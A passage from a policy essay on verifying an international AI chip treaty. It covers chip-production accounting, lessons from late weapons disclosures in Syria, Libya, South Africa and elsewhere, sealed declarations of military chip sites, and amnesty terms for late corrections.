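Using a chip leaves no physical residue comparable to North Korea's plutonium waste. The heat is gone within minutes, and a processor that trained a dangerous model looks the same afterwards as one that forecast the weather. Data centres keep logs of what their chips did, but a government hiding something would delete or rewrite them. If the chips had been removed, an inspector couldn't tell from swabbing the empty hall that it had held 20,000 of them a year earlier.

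Chip manufacturing allows a calculation similar to South Africa's uranium balance. Factories make chips on silicon wafers, so the number of working chips is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of chips on each wafer and the share that work. For example, if a country's factories processed 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large AI chips each, and 70 per cent of the chips worked, the country made 420,000 working chips.

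But the share of chips that work can vary, unlike the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium. If inspectors knew only that between 60 and 80 per cent worked, the true number of working chips could be from 360,000 to 480,000. A government with 480,000 working chips could hide 120,000 of them by claiming a 60 per cent success rate. On the draft treaty's figures, that many H100s could reach the limit for banned training in less than three hours.

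Inspectors could narrow the range by checking purchases of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, since each chip model uses a known amount. They could also ask factories to keep failed chips for counting. Both checks would work better for chips made after the treaty begins than for existing stock, because most factories will have thrown away their old failed chips.

Imported chips are easier to account for because the importing government cannot alter the foreign seller's records. There were no such records for South Africa's uranium or North Korea's plutonium. Sales records would be least independent of the declaring government in the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and in China, which makes some of its own, and any serious treaty would have to include both countries.

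### Whether leniency brought out the hidden stocks

| Country | What it first left out | How it came to light | What other countries did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | About 16 tonnes of chemical agent | A later government found it | Helped destroy it |
| Libya | Several hundred filled munitions | A new government reported them after Gaddafi fell | Helped destroy them |
| Syria | Munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities, so far | A new government gave inspectors access | Suspended Assad's government, then restored Syria's rights |
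| South Africa | The fact that it had built bombs | De Klerk disclosed it after dismantling them | Accepted it after inspections |
| North Korea | Earlier separations of plutonium | Inspectors took samples | Referred it to the Security Council |

These regimes treat governments that declare late rather like people who come forward under an amnesty. A government that corrects its declaration voluntarily usually pays no penalty and may get help. But nobody promises this in advance, and there is no date after which the terms get worse. The government must also destroy what it declares, so if it wants to keep its weapons, declaring them is closer to confiscation without compensation than to registration.

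A government's declaration does not protect individuals. Syria has 18 suspects in custody over chemical attacks, including senior officers. Withholding protection is right for people accused of gassing civilians, but it also means that an official who knows about a hidden stockpile may incriminate himself by revealing it. A chip treaty could be more lenient toward such officials, because possessing undeclared chips doesn't directly harm anyone.

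Political change explains the late disclosures better than leniency does. Syria could have amended its declaration with almost no penalty for 11 years, and it still hid bombs until Assad fell. Gaddafi got most of his sanctions lifted in 2004 but kept the munitions. South Africa disclosed its bombs under the same party that had built them, but only after that party had decided it no longer wanted them. In each case, the weapons had become worth less to whoever was in power by the time of disclosure, so *Vh*, the value of hiding, had fallen.

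Outside pressure and rewards persuaded governments to declare large stocks. The threat of air strikes led Syria to declare 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the prospect of normal relations led Libya to declare most of what it is known to have had. Pressure and rewards worked less well on the remaining stocks, which were small enough to hide and which the rulers most wanted to keep. According to *Syria’s Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, by the Israeli research centre Alma, Western countries continued to offer rewards after Assad fell, making cooperation with the OPCW a condition of lifting sanctions and giving economic help. Nobody can therefore say how much the new Syrian government would have disclosed without them.

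Five cases are a small sample, and they leave out any government whose hidden weapons were never found. None of these regimes has offered a proper amnesty, with full forgiveness before a fixed date and penalties afterwards. The cases show that an open-ended chance to correct a declaration is not enough to make a determined ruler honest, but they leave open whether a proper amnesty would work better.

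### Asking governments for their military chips

A chip treaty would have to cover military and intelligence agencies, or a government could hide any cluster by giving it to the army. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would follow its 120-day register with a ban on clusters larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites and would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Few defence ministries would accept these terms for computers that hold their secrets.

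Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armies and spies will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to regulate that work anyway. They think governments could not today verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to run private checks. These tools would only cover chips whose location is known, so they would not find a data centre that a government had not declared.

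The first declaration should therefore list only the number, model and location of each agency's chips, leaving their use for a later agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection, and an army could likewise cover its screens and cables while inspectors counted racks and read serial numbers.

A government could publish its total number of chips but submit its list of sites in sealed form, so that an enemy could not use the list to choose targets. For each site, it would combine the address, the number of chips and a long random number, run them through a one-way function and submit the result. Other governments could not read the entry but would notice if it were changed later. Inspectors would pick entries at random, and the government would reveal the information behind those entries and let the inspectors visit the sites.

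The sealed list would also help show whether the declaration was complete. If a satellite image or a defector revealed a data centre, the government would have to open a matching entry or admit that it had never declared the site. The method still depends on somebody finding the site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government might put a data centre underground, or inside a power station where its electricity use would not stand out.

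Other governments could improve on the Chemical Weapons Convention's terms by agreeing to forgive any correction that arrives before inspectors have asked about the site in writing, and to penalise any that arrives afterwards. To be forgiven under this rule, Syria would have had to volunteer its secrets rather than admit what inspectors had already found. The date of the written question would also set the deadline, which would avoid arguments over what the government knew.

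A new government should get full forgiveness for what its predecessor hid if it reports what it finds within a set time. It should also inherit the duty to declare, as the OPCW insists Syria's new government did. The treaty could also offer asylum to officials who reveal hidden chips, since their country may regard them as traitors.

These terms would probably help most with governments that are unsure whether to cheat, or that have lost track of what their agencies own. They would do little to stop a ruler who is willing to risk sanctions for a secret cluster. The rest of the weapons in Syria and Libya came to light only when such a ruler fell, which took 11 years in Syria and seven in Libya. After that long, most hidden chips would be scrap, and any models trained on them would already exist.
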